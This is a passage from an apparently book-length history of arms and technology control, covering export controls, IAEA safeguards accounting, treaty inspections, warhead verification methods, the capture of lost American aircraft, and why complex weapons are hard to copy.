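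ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues the opposite, that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked. The disagreement is partly about what counts as working. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival despite the embargo, but the economist Philip Hanson thought it had probably delayed Soviet weapons, and a Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno accept that such delays are plausible. Their suggestion that controls, including those on AI chips, may be speeding up Chinese innovation is harder to support, because nobody knows what the same companies would have achieved with unrestricted access. Their case for a short control list is stronger, because allies are more likely to enforce controls that restrict little of their trade, and licensing officers with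 fewer applications have more time to look for smugglers like Richard Müller.

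## Inspections and treaty verification, 1957–2026

Export controls can slow a buyer down, but they do not show other governments what it is doing with the equipment and materials it already has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work a decade after the Baruch Plan stalled, checks this for nuclear material. Most of its present work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

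### Accounting for nuclear material

Under safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, a state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and describes the design of each plant. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the state should send preliminary plans for a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The agency uses the plans to divide the site into accounting areas and choose where it will measure material. Its inspectors then check that the finished building matches the plans.

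The operator keeps accounts for each area, much as a bank does. At the end of each period, usually a year, it measures everything in the area and compares the result with the books:

*missing material* = *opening stock* + *receipts* − *shipments* − *closing stock*

The IAEA judges any gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Critics consider these figures too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could make a small bomb with about 1 kg.

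Staff at a plant that handles sealed fuel rods can count them and should find no gap, but a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium will always have one, because some material sticks in the pipes and every instrument has an error. Suppose such a plant in Arden separates 7,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 70 kg. Under the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, the chance of a false alarm is usually limited to one in twenty, so inspectors could raise the alarm only when the gap exceeded 1.645 × 70, or about 115 kg. For the gap to have a 95 per cent chance of exceeding that threshold, a theft would have to be twice as large, about 230 kg, which is almost 29 significant quantities. Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a similar calculation in 1990. The IAEA reduces the problem by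 drawing up balances more often and monitoring the plant with its own instruments.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring the same material at every visit. A traditional IAEA seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Technicians photograph the random scratches inside the cap before issuing it and check them against the photograph when an inspector brings the cap back, so a substitute would not match. The seal makes it hard, though not impossible, to open a container unnoticed. Cameras in tamper-proof housings do the same for rooms and storage ponds.

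Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could make bomb components from plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days, from pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks, from the plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. The 2001 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary gave detection goals of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium free of reactor waste, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. A state that diverted plutonium metal could therefore have its components ready about three weeks before the detection deadline. The IAEA now plans inspections for each state based on the steps that state would have to take to get material for a bomb.

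### Checking a storeroom by sample

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every item. Suppose Arden stores 100 containers, each with 1.6 kg of plutonium, and has secretly emptied five of them and refilled them with another metal. It has taken 8 kg, exactly one significant quantity. If there are *N* containers, of which *r* are false, and inspectors check *n* at random, the probability that they find at least one false container is

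*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance of picking only genuine containers. If the inspectors check 20, all five false ones must be among the 80 they leave alone, and the chance of that is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

The inspectors therefore detect the theft about 68 per cent of the time. The IAEA's 2001 edition used 90 per cent as its "high" detection probability, which would require them to check 37 containers, and 20 per cent as its "low" one, which would require five.

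Even the low level of detection probability may deter a state. Detection probability is *τ* in Coe and Vaynman's model, and with the figures in the earlier example, a deal can hold once *τ* passes about 22 per cent. Checking five containers gives a 23 per cent chance of detection. However, inspectors cannot calculate the threshold in practice because they do not know how much a government thinks it would gain from a bomb.

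Arden could also steal 80 grams from every container. Any container the inspectors chose would then be short, but only by 5 per cent, which a quick radiation check might miss. Inspectors therefore check many items roughly and a few precisely, by sending small samples to a laboratory. They must also keep secret which containers they will check, or Arden could fill those before they arrive.

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state where it applied safeguards, and the wording depends on what the state has agreed to. For 2024, the agency concluded that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All three have nuclear weapons, but they made them from material that the IAEA has no right to inspect.

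### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. Inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, checked the reactor fuel and found none missing. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) the right to search the whole country. They found that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium by several methods. It had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had never entered.

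Iraq had invested most heavily in calutrons, machines that use large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes by weight. The United States had used them in the Second World War and later published much of the design, but few Western analysts expected anyone to revive such a costly method. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying calutron parts. In September Iraqi officials kept another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to give back documents it had found. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its IAEA-inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb before the agency could react.

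The IAEA's accounts had been correct but incomplete. Its agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether declared or not, and let the agency ask for special inspections at other sites. In practice, inspectors had checked only what Iraq declared, because member governments wanted predictable visits that did not disrupt their industries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, similarly separates checks on declared uses of computing power from the search for undeclared ones.

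In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to look for undeclared nuclear work. It could do some of this under existing agreements, for example by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths and analysing the dust for particles of enriched uranium or plutonium. For the rest it needed new legal powers, which it set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol also reports its uranium mines, its nuclear research even where no nuclear material is involved, its production of items such as centrifuge parts, and certain exports. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The state may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

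More than 140 states now apply the protocol, which is voluntary. The IAEA can reach its "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only for these states. Special inspections have proved a poor substitute for the protocol. In 1992 the agency's analysis of North Korean plutonium did not match the history North Korea had declared. In early 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected there was nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty.

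Iraq also shows why a host might fear inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to listen to Iraqi military communications, the risk at the centre of Coe and Vaynman's model. Iraq later showed the danger of ignoring inspectors' findings. In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his teams had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and their own search teams found no sign of one either.

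### Iran after the attacks

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors. They returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn under an arrangement negotiated in Cairo, according to an IAEA statement of November 2025. Iran cancelled the arrangement on 20 November after the board passed another resolution. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel began a new campaign on 28 February 2026.

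Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the power station site at Bushehr during the reporting period. They received no information about the rest, including the seven that had held nuclear material before the 2025 attacks damaged them. The agency estimates that just before those attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. This contained at most 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency does not know how much remains or where it is. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, and the agency had asked to look inside. Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, whose exact location it has not disclosed.

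The gaps in inspection began before the war, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Since then, inspectors have not been able to visit the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges. Even if they recovered all the declared uranium, they could not rule out a small enrichment plant elsewhere.

In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), considers action there unlikely because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any measure. In a joint statement to the board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States said they had already delayed the step for more than a year. Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month but no other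 site. In November the agency repeated that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The four governments replied that, according to the IAEA, no technical or safety reason prevented it. Iran has also given a military reason. It told the IAEA in February that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its security. In November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), it told the agency that they could not resume until the American military threat ended. The refusal is weak evidence of Iran's intentions, because a government might say this either to hide material for a bomb or because it expected an inspector's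 report to guide the next air strike. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing the damaged plants, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, but the uranium could be somewhere else.

### Counting missiles from orbit

The first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range missiles, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. Neither country accepted inspectors. They relied instead on national technical means, mainly photographic satellites, which the United States had operated successfully since 1960. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hinder verification by deliberate concealment.

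Negotiators chose limits that a satellite could check. Analysts could count missile silos, which take many months to dig and cannot move, and submarines in the shipyard, but not missiles stored indoors or warheads under a missile's nose cone. The 1979 SALT II treaty, which the US Senate never approved, based its warhead rule on tests. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying several.

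In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help to direct interceptors. Despite the photographs, the United States could not make Soviet officials accept that the radar broke the treaty. They insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

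### Inspectors at the factory gate

By the 1980s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile that crews could hide in a forest or a garage, so satellites alone could not confirm that none remained. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit on numbers, because finding a single missile proves a violation.

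Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with photographs and dimensions, and updated it every six months. Inspectors checked the list at the start, watched the destruction, and visited former bases at short notice to confirm that they were empty. Crews blew up, burned, crushed or launched the missiles. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Both governments could remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles, so they never had to show each other the inside of a warhead.

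The Soviet Union assembled the SS-20 at a factory in Votkinsk that also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked alike in their launch canisters, so up to thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20. They measured the cargo and could have a few canisters opened each year. They also installed an X-ray machine to measure the diameter of the missile's second stage. Joseph Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), describes a dispute over the machine in March 1990. The two sides had not settled how to operate it, so Soviet managers sent out several missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor factory in Utah.

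The inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the destruction was complete. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 km. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested over long ranges from a fixed launcher. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first tested the 9M729 over a long range from a fixed launcher, then over a short range from a truck, so that neither test alone would look like a violation. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 km and put one on display in January 2019. American officials did not attend, because looking at the missile would not reveal its range.

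The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. It was also unhappy that China, which was never a party, could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked. The inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have settled the argument about the 9M729, because other factories made cruise missiles. But the case shows how much a treaty is weakened when a state can no longer ask to inspect a suspicious building.

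### What lapsed with New START

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments exchanged full data every six months and notified each other of movements and changes. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, the crew removed its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were kept under covers. If the hosts said a covered object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check with a neutron detector.

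The governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The United States then withheld its own data. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington had not formally accepted when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

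The numerical limits lapsed that day, along with the two governments' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and the legal rights to data and inspections, which neither side had been using. The satellites still work, and each government can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers. Both governments are much less sure how many warheads are on each missile, because both have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could, and crews can add more from storage inside a closed building.

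### Chemical weapons and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most extensive inspection system of any treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored their destruction. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished destroying the last one in July 2023. The OPCW also inspects commercial plants that make or use chemicals suitable for weapons.

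Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory to look for undeclared weapons. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. No member has ever asked for one. A government that accuses a rival might have to reveal how it knew where to look. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the rival had moved the evidence, the accuser would look foolish and might face a challenge in return. Members have preferred to raise their doubts privately.

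Those doubts were often justified. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin nerve agent attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. OPCW investigators later found that its declaration was incomplete and that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after it joined. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, according to British investigators. Inspectors had verified the destruction of Russia's very large declared arsenal, but this could not rule out the few grams needed for an assassination.

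The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. A member can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. It thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, and it was willing to accept a ban it could not check. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1979, an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

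A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than a ban on chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent for a battle, and making it takes ingredients that have few other uses in such amounts. Bacteria multiply from a sample in a vial, so inspectors have no threshold quantity to look for, like the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear accounting. The same steel vessels can grow anthrax for a weapon or for a vaccine, and a crew can sterilise them within hours. Inspectors would also see the strains and production methods that drug companies most want to protect.

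Members negotiated on declarations and visits from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies and defensive research. The first objection is strong but not decisive, because earlier inspections had found evidence of hidden programmes. When American and British specialists visited four Soviet laboratories in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research and left convinced that the programme was offensive. In Iraq, UNSCOM could not account for about 17 tonnes of imported nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than the country's hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. UNSCOM had wide powers and several years in a defeated country, and no drug company or government would accept routine visits on those terms. Still,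 its success suggests that inspectors could at least have made a large programme much harder to hide.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

No treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that a particular object is a nuclear warhead. They would need to under an agreement to dismantle warheads, since a state could otherwise hand over imitations and keep the real ones. Warheads are easy to detect by their radiation. In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists held a gamma-ray detector over a launch tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and identified plutonium and uranium-235 in the warhead inside. But a specialist can also use a detailed gamma-ray spectrum to learn about a warhead's materials and construction, which governments keep secret.

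An information barrier is a sealed computer that takes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only a red or green light. At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to Russian officials on a real plutonium component from a weapon. It checked whether the object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and metal rather than oxide, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. It also checked the plutonium's age and the object's symmetry. Russian scientists later built a similar device.

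These devices measured what they were supposed to, but it is harder to make both sides trust them. The host must be sure that the box does not store or transmit the secret data, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch that turns the light green. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway built a barrier together to find out whether a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could agree on one. Inspectors can also ask for several identical boxes, choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University proposed using a 1970s processor, the type in the Apple II home computer. Its circuits are large enough to examine under a microscope, and its makers could hardly have tampered with it with a future treaty in mind.

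Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston took a different approach in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), in which the secret data never exist. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into an array of detectors, each of which keeps a running count. Beforehand, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count that the reference warhead would bring up to a fixed total.

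Suppose the total is 5,000 and the reference warhead lets 1,400 neutrons through to one detector. The host loads that detector with 3,600 counts. If the inspected object is identical to the reference warhead, this detector and all the others read about 5,000, and the inspector sees a uniform image that contains no information about the design. Random variation is about √5,000, or 71 counts. If the object is a fake that lets 1,700 neutrons through, the detector reads 5,300. The excess of 300 is more than four times the usual variation, so the inspector knows something is wrong.

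The host might cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. Half the time, the inspector would use a set loaded for the fake on the genuine warhead, and the uneven image would reveal the cheating. Repeating the test would raise the chance of detection.

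Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton tested the method in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, and could tell when someone had changed the pattern. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a related technique that uses high-energy photons to make each isotope emit its characteristic radiation. A metal foil of secret composition scrambles the signal before the inspector sees it. Vavrek's team could detect when lead had replaced depleted uranium in simple models of a warhead. The models contained no plutonium or explosives, and nobody has yet used either method to inspect a real warhead.

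The inspector also needs a reference warhead that is certain to be genuine. The best suggestion is to take one at random from a missile on alert, where a state is unlikely to keep a dummy, but this would require access that neither the United States nor Russia has ever granted. Even a perfect test covers only the warheads the host presents. As in Iraq, inspectors would still have to search for what the host did not declare, and a warhead is small enough to hide in a van.

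## Lost aircraft and the difficulty of copying complex weapons, 1991–2026

Combat and accidents kept putting American aircraft within reach of people who could take them apart. The United States came out of the Cold War with a long lead in military aviation. In the 1991 war against Iraq, its F-117 stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad repeatedly without a loss, and other governments wanted to know how stealth worked.

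### The F-117 and its missing parts

The F-117's flat panels reflected most radio waves away from the radar that had sent them, and its coating absorbed some of the rest. On 27 March 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with an SA-3, an old Soviet missile. American forces rescued the pilot but did not recover the wreckage. Local people collected pieces of it, some the size of small cars, as souvenirs, according to CBS News' *Chinese Stealth Jet May Use U.S. Technology*.

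Belgrade's aviation museum displays the F-117's left wing, cockpit canopy and ejection seat. Aviation Week's *Russians Admit Testing F-117 Lost In Yugoslavia* reports that Russian officials admitted in 2001 that they were using other parts to improve their air defences. A former department head at Belgrade's Military Technical Institute later said that the Russians had received an entire wing, according to the Associated Press (2011).

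China allegedly obtained parts of the aircraft too. Admiral Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief at the time, said his intelligence service had reported Chinese agents crossing the area and buying parts from farmers. He made the claim public in January 2011, days after China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew, but offered no documents. An unnamed Chinese defence official dismissed it as a smear. James Lewis, in CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?*, gives the denial no weight. He writes that China was helping Serbia and had earlier collected and tested pieces of an American satellite after a Chinese rocket exploded. But he concludes that there is not enough evidence to say whether the J-20 used American technology.

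China probably got some pieces, because so many people were carrying them off, but nobody outside China has established which pieces it got or what its engineers learned from them. Gilli and Gilli overstate the evidence when they write that China "managed to obtain" the aircraft.

American generals said the loss of the F-117 had done little harm. "It doesn't worry me," General John Jumper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth*. He had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the F-117 was a 1970s design, and the United States was already developing its successors.

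### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001, the US Navy lost an aircraft carrying far more secret information. A Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3, a propeller aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals, about 70 miles from the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 fell 14,000 feet before Lieutenant Shane Osborn regained control and landed at a Chinese air base. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days and insisted on returning the aircraft in pieces. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) reports that the two governments disagreed about who had caused the collision and whether China had a right to inspect the aircraft.

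The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017) reproduces the secret report that the Navy and the NSA completed in July 2001. The investigators questioned the crew, examined the returned aircraft and re-enacted the destruction of sensitive material to see how well it had worked. They concluded that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive into the sea. About 40 minutes passed between the collision and the landing, but the crew spent the first part of it preparing to bail out. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) cites a crew member who said they had only about 20 minutes for the work.

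Much of what had gone wrong on the *Pueblo* went wrong again. Only one crew member had ever taken part in a destruction drill in flight. The aircraft had no shredder, so the crew tore up documents by hand and scattered the pieces around the cabin. The fire axe was blunt and its handle was too short. They stamped on laptops and beat them against a desk, which damaged the cases but could leave the data recoverable. They smashed the screens and controls of the interception equipment but left its most valuable parts, the tuners and signal processors, intact.

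The crew threw most of the cipher keys out of the emergency hatch, but 16 stayed on board. A manual on how the United States exploits foreign signals also remained, as did the personal details of several dozen NSA and Navy employees who were not on the flight. One computer contained instructions for processing more than two dozen types of signal that command centres exchange with radars, missiles and fighters, including the signals of China, Russia, North Korea and American allies.

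The investigators rated the damage to American ciphers as low because the designers had assumed that an enemy would capture the machines, as the NSA had noted with relief in 1968. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced every exposed key except one for the Global Positioning System. That key had 250,000 users and took almost two weeks to replace. The investigators rated the damage to local eavesdropping on China as medium. By July they had not seen any country change its communications because of the loss, but three months was a short time for such changes to appear.

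The designers of the eavesdropping equipment assumed that a crew would destroy it before an enemy could take it, so they did not make it safe if captured. The investigators wanted the military to give it the same kind of protection as the cipher machines, for example by encrypting the contents of laptops so that a captured one would be useless.

### Raising the F-35C

The US Navy lost one of its newest stealth fighters, an F-35C, on 24 January 2022. The jet struck the end of the flight deck while landing on the carrier USS *Carl Vinson* in the South China Sea, and the pilot ejected as it slid overboard. The crash injured seven people. Commentators speculated that China might try to reach the wreck first, though its foreign ministry said the country had no interest in the aircraft.

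The wreck lay about 12,400 feet (3,780 metres) down. A remotely operated vehicle attached lifting lines to it, and a crane on a chartered ship raised it on 2 March. The recovery came 37 days after the accident, whereas the CIA had needed six years to reach K-129. A fighter is far lighter than a submarine, undersea robots had improved greatly, and the Navy could work openly because it was recovering its own property. There is no public evidence that anyone else touched the wreck.

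After a Japanese F-35A crashed in the Pacific in April 2019, American and Japanese ships searched for about two months but recovered only part of it.

### Building aircraft to be lost

By 2022 the Defense Department had been applying the cipher designers' approach to weapons for more than twenty years. In 1999 its head of procurement told weapons programme managers to build in anti-tamper measures. A specialist office opened at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio the following year, according to Cain's master's thesis, *Anti-Tamper Technology* (2013). Before that, armed forces had mostly guarded their weapons and hoped that little would survive a crash or an explosion.

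A programme's managers first decide which parts would do the most harm in an opponent's hands. These are usually software, the keys that unlock it, and a few critical components such as signal processors. Engineers can encrypt the software and decrypt it only inside a protected chip. They can also rewrite it so that it works the same but is very hard for an outsider to understand. They may keep the keys in self-erasing memory and cover a critical chip with a coating that destroys the circuits if the coating is removed.

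Cain describes the aim of these measures as making exploitation so slow and expensive that the owner will have fielded a new version before anyone succeeds. If Boria needs four years to read the software in Arden's radar, and Arden replaces that software every three years, Boria will learn how to jam a version that Arden no longer uses. But it may also learn about methods that Arden has kept in the new version.

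Anti-tamper protection adds weight, heat and testing, and a false alarm could disable a working aircraft. Mechanics may have to send a sealed box back to the factory instead of repairing it at the base. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal programmes, reported that managers were struggling to apply the policy, partly because protection cost more when they added it late in a weapon's development. Total costs are hard to find. Cain repeats a second-hand figure from the trade press of $603 million for a 2003 contract covering anti-tamper work on the F-35, but the contract may have included other changes for foreign buyers.

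Anti-tamper measures also can't hide a wing's shape or erase its coating, so the owner has to rely on both being hard to reproduce even when a copier can see them.

### Why complexity protects the leader

Gilli and Gilli argue that this difficulty has grown enormously. They dispute the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a country that starts late can catch up cheaply by using what the leaders have already discovered. They accept that this once worked, because in the early twentieth century a rising power needed mainly money and large factories, and could get much of the skill from civilian industry. Carmakers began making aircraft engines during the First World War, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable one within a year.

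Growth in the number of components and lines of code ended this in two ways. First, a copier now needs a much larger industrial base, which only weapons work can build. Civilian companies have little use for stealth coatings or for test pilots who know how an enemy fights. Even a rich country with excellent civilian industry can therefore do badly. Japan spent years working with American companies on its F-2 fighter, which was no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

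Second, more of the necessary knowledge is tacit, and it is now spread across organisations too large for a spy to recruit or a rival to hire. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector would know only a fraction of the design. Complete records might not be enough either. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few notes and almost all the specialists had left. This is a small example of the reinvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted.

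One person with inside knowledge can still help a rival country develop weapons. In January 2011 an American court sentenced Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, to 32 years in prison for selling secrets to China. According to the Associated Press, prosecutors said he had helped China design a stealthy cruise missile. Designing a missile is a much smaller task than building a bomber, which suggests that a single feature is easier to copy than a whole aircraft.

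*Advanced Technology Acquisition Strategies of the People's Republic of China* (Boyd, Lewis and Pollack, 2010) had already reported similar doubts among specialists. Some thought that advanced weapons' dependence on software might have made it impractical to copy them from samples. Others thought a copy would bring only temporary equality, because the owner of the original would keep improving it.

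### The Dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with steam turbines and a main armament entirely of big guns. It made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had resisted larger ships because of their cost and held back German research on turbines.

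Germany caught up within three to five years anyway. By 1910–11 its companies were making turbines as good as British ones. Krupp, its leading steelmaker, produced six-inch armour about as strong as a foreign competitor's eight-inch plate, and German chemists developed better propellant for the guns. The navy bought a British rangefinder and found that its own worked about as well. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German heavy shells hit their targets, against 2.45 per cent of British ones.

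China had more help in matching the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its economy and military budget were growing much faster than Germany's had, and Western companies had set up aircraft businesses there. Hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also bought Russian aircraft and engines, and began building Russia's Su-27 fighter under licence.

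The J-20 entered service in 2017, about two decades after work on it began. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in several respects. Small wings near the nose, called canards, made it easier to detect from the front, and parts of its sides and rear were not stealthy. China had spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, so the fighter had to fly with weaker Russian or Chinese engines. The Chinese engines in the older J-11, an unlicensed version of the Su-27, were also troublesome. At one point they reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 hours for the original Russian engines.

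The comparison of costs is less convincing. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and conclude that imitation made China's aircraft only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper. Those prices make it 16 to 30 per cent cheaper. The prices also exclude each country's development spending, where an imitator would expect to save most.

Two cases can show that money, open trade and large-scale espionage are not enough to copy a complex weapon quickly, but they cannot show how much of the delay came from complexity, because the two countries started with different industrial strengths. Germany already had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies when it set out to copy the *Dreadnought*, while China had only built aircraft to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A country with Germany's relative strengths might have matched the F-22 sooner.

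Gilli and Gilli anticipate this objection by asking what it would cost the United States to copy its own weapons. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that just restarting F-22 production, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost about $10 billion. This is a good example, though some of that money would have gone on replacing tools and obsolete parts rather than recovering lost knowledge.

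### Critics and replies

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, suggested in The Diplomat that the *Dreadnought* might have been easy to copy because of the kind of innovation it was. It combined guns, turbines and armour that several countries could already make. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the first part of their reply in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli agreed that some kinds of innovation are harder to copy than others, but thought that the growth of complexity over 150 years mattered far more. That is plausible, but their two cases differ in both complexity and kind of innovation, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more.

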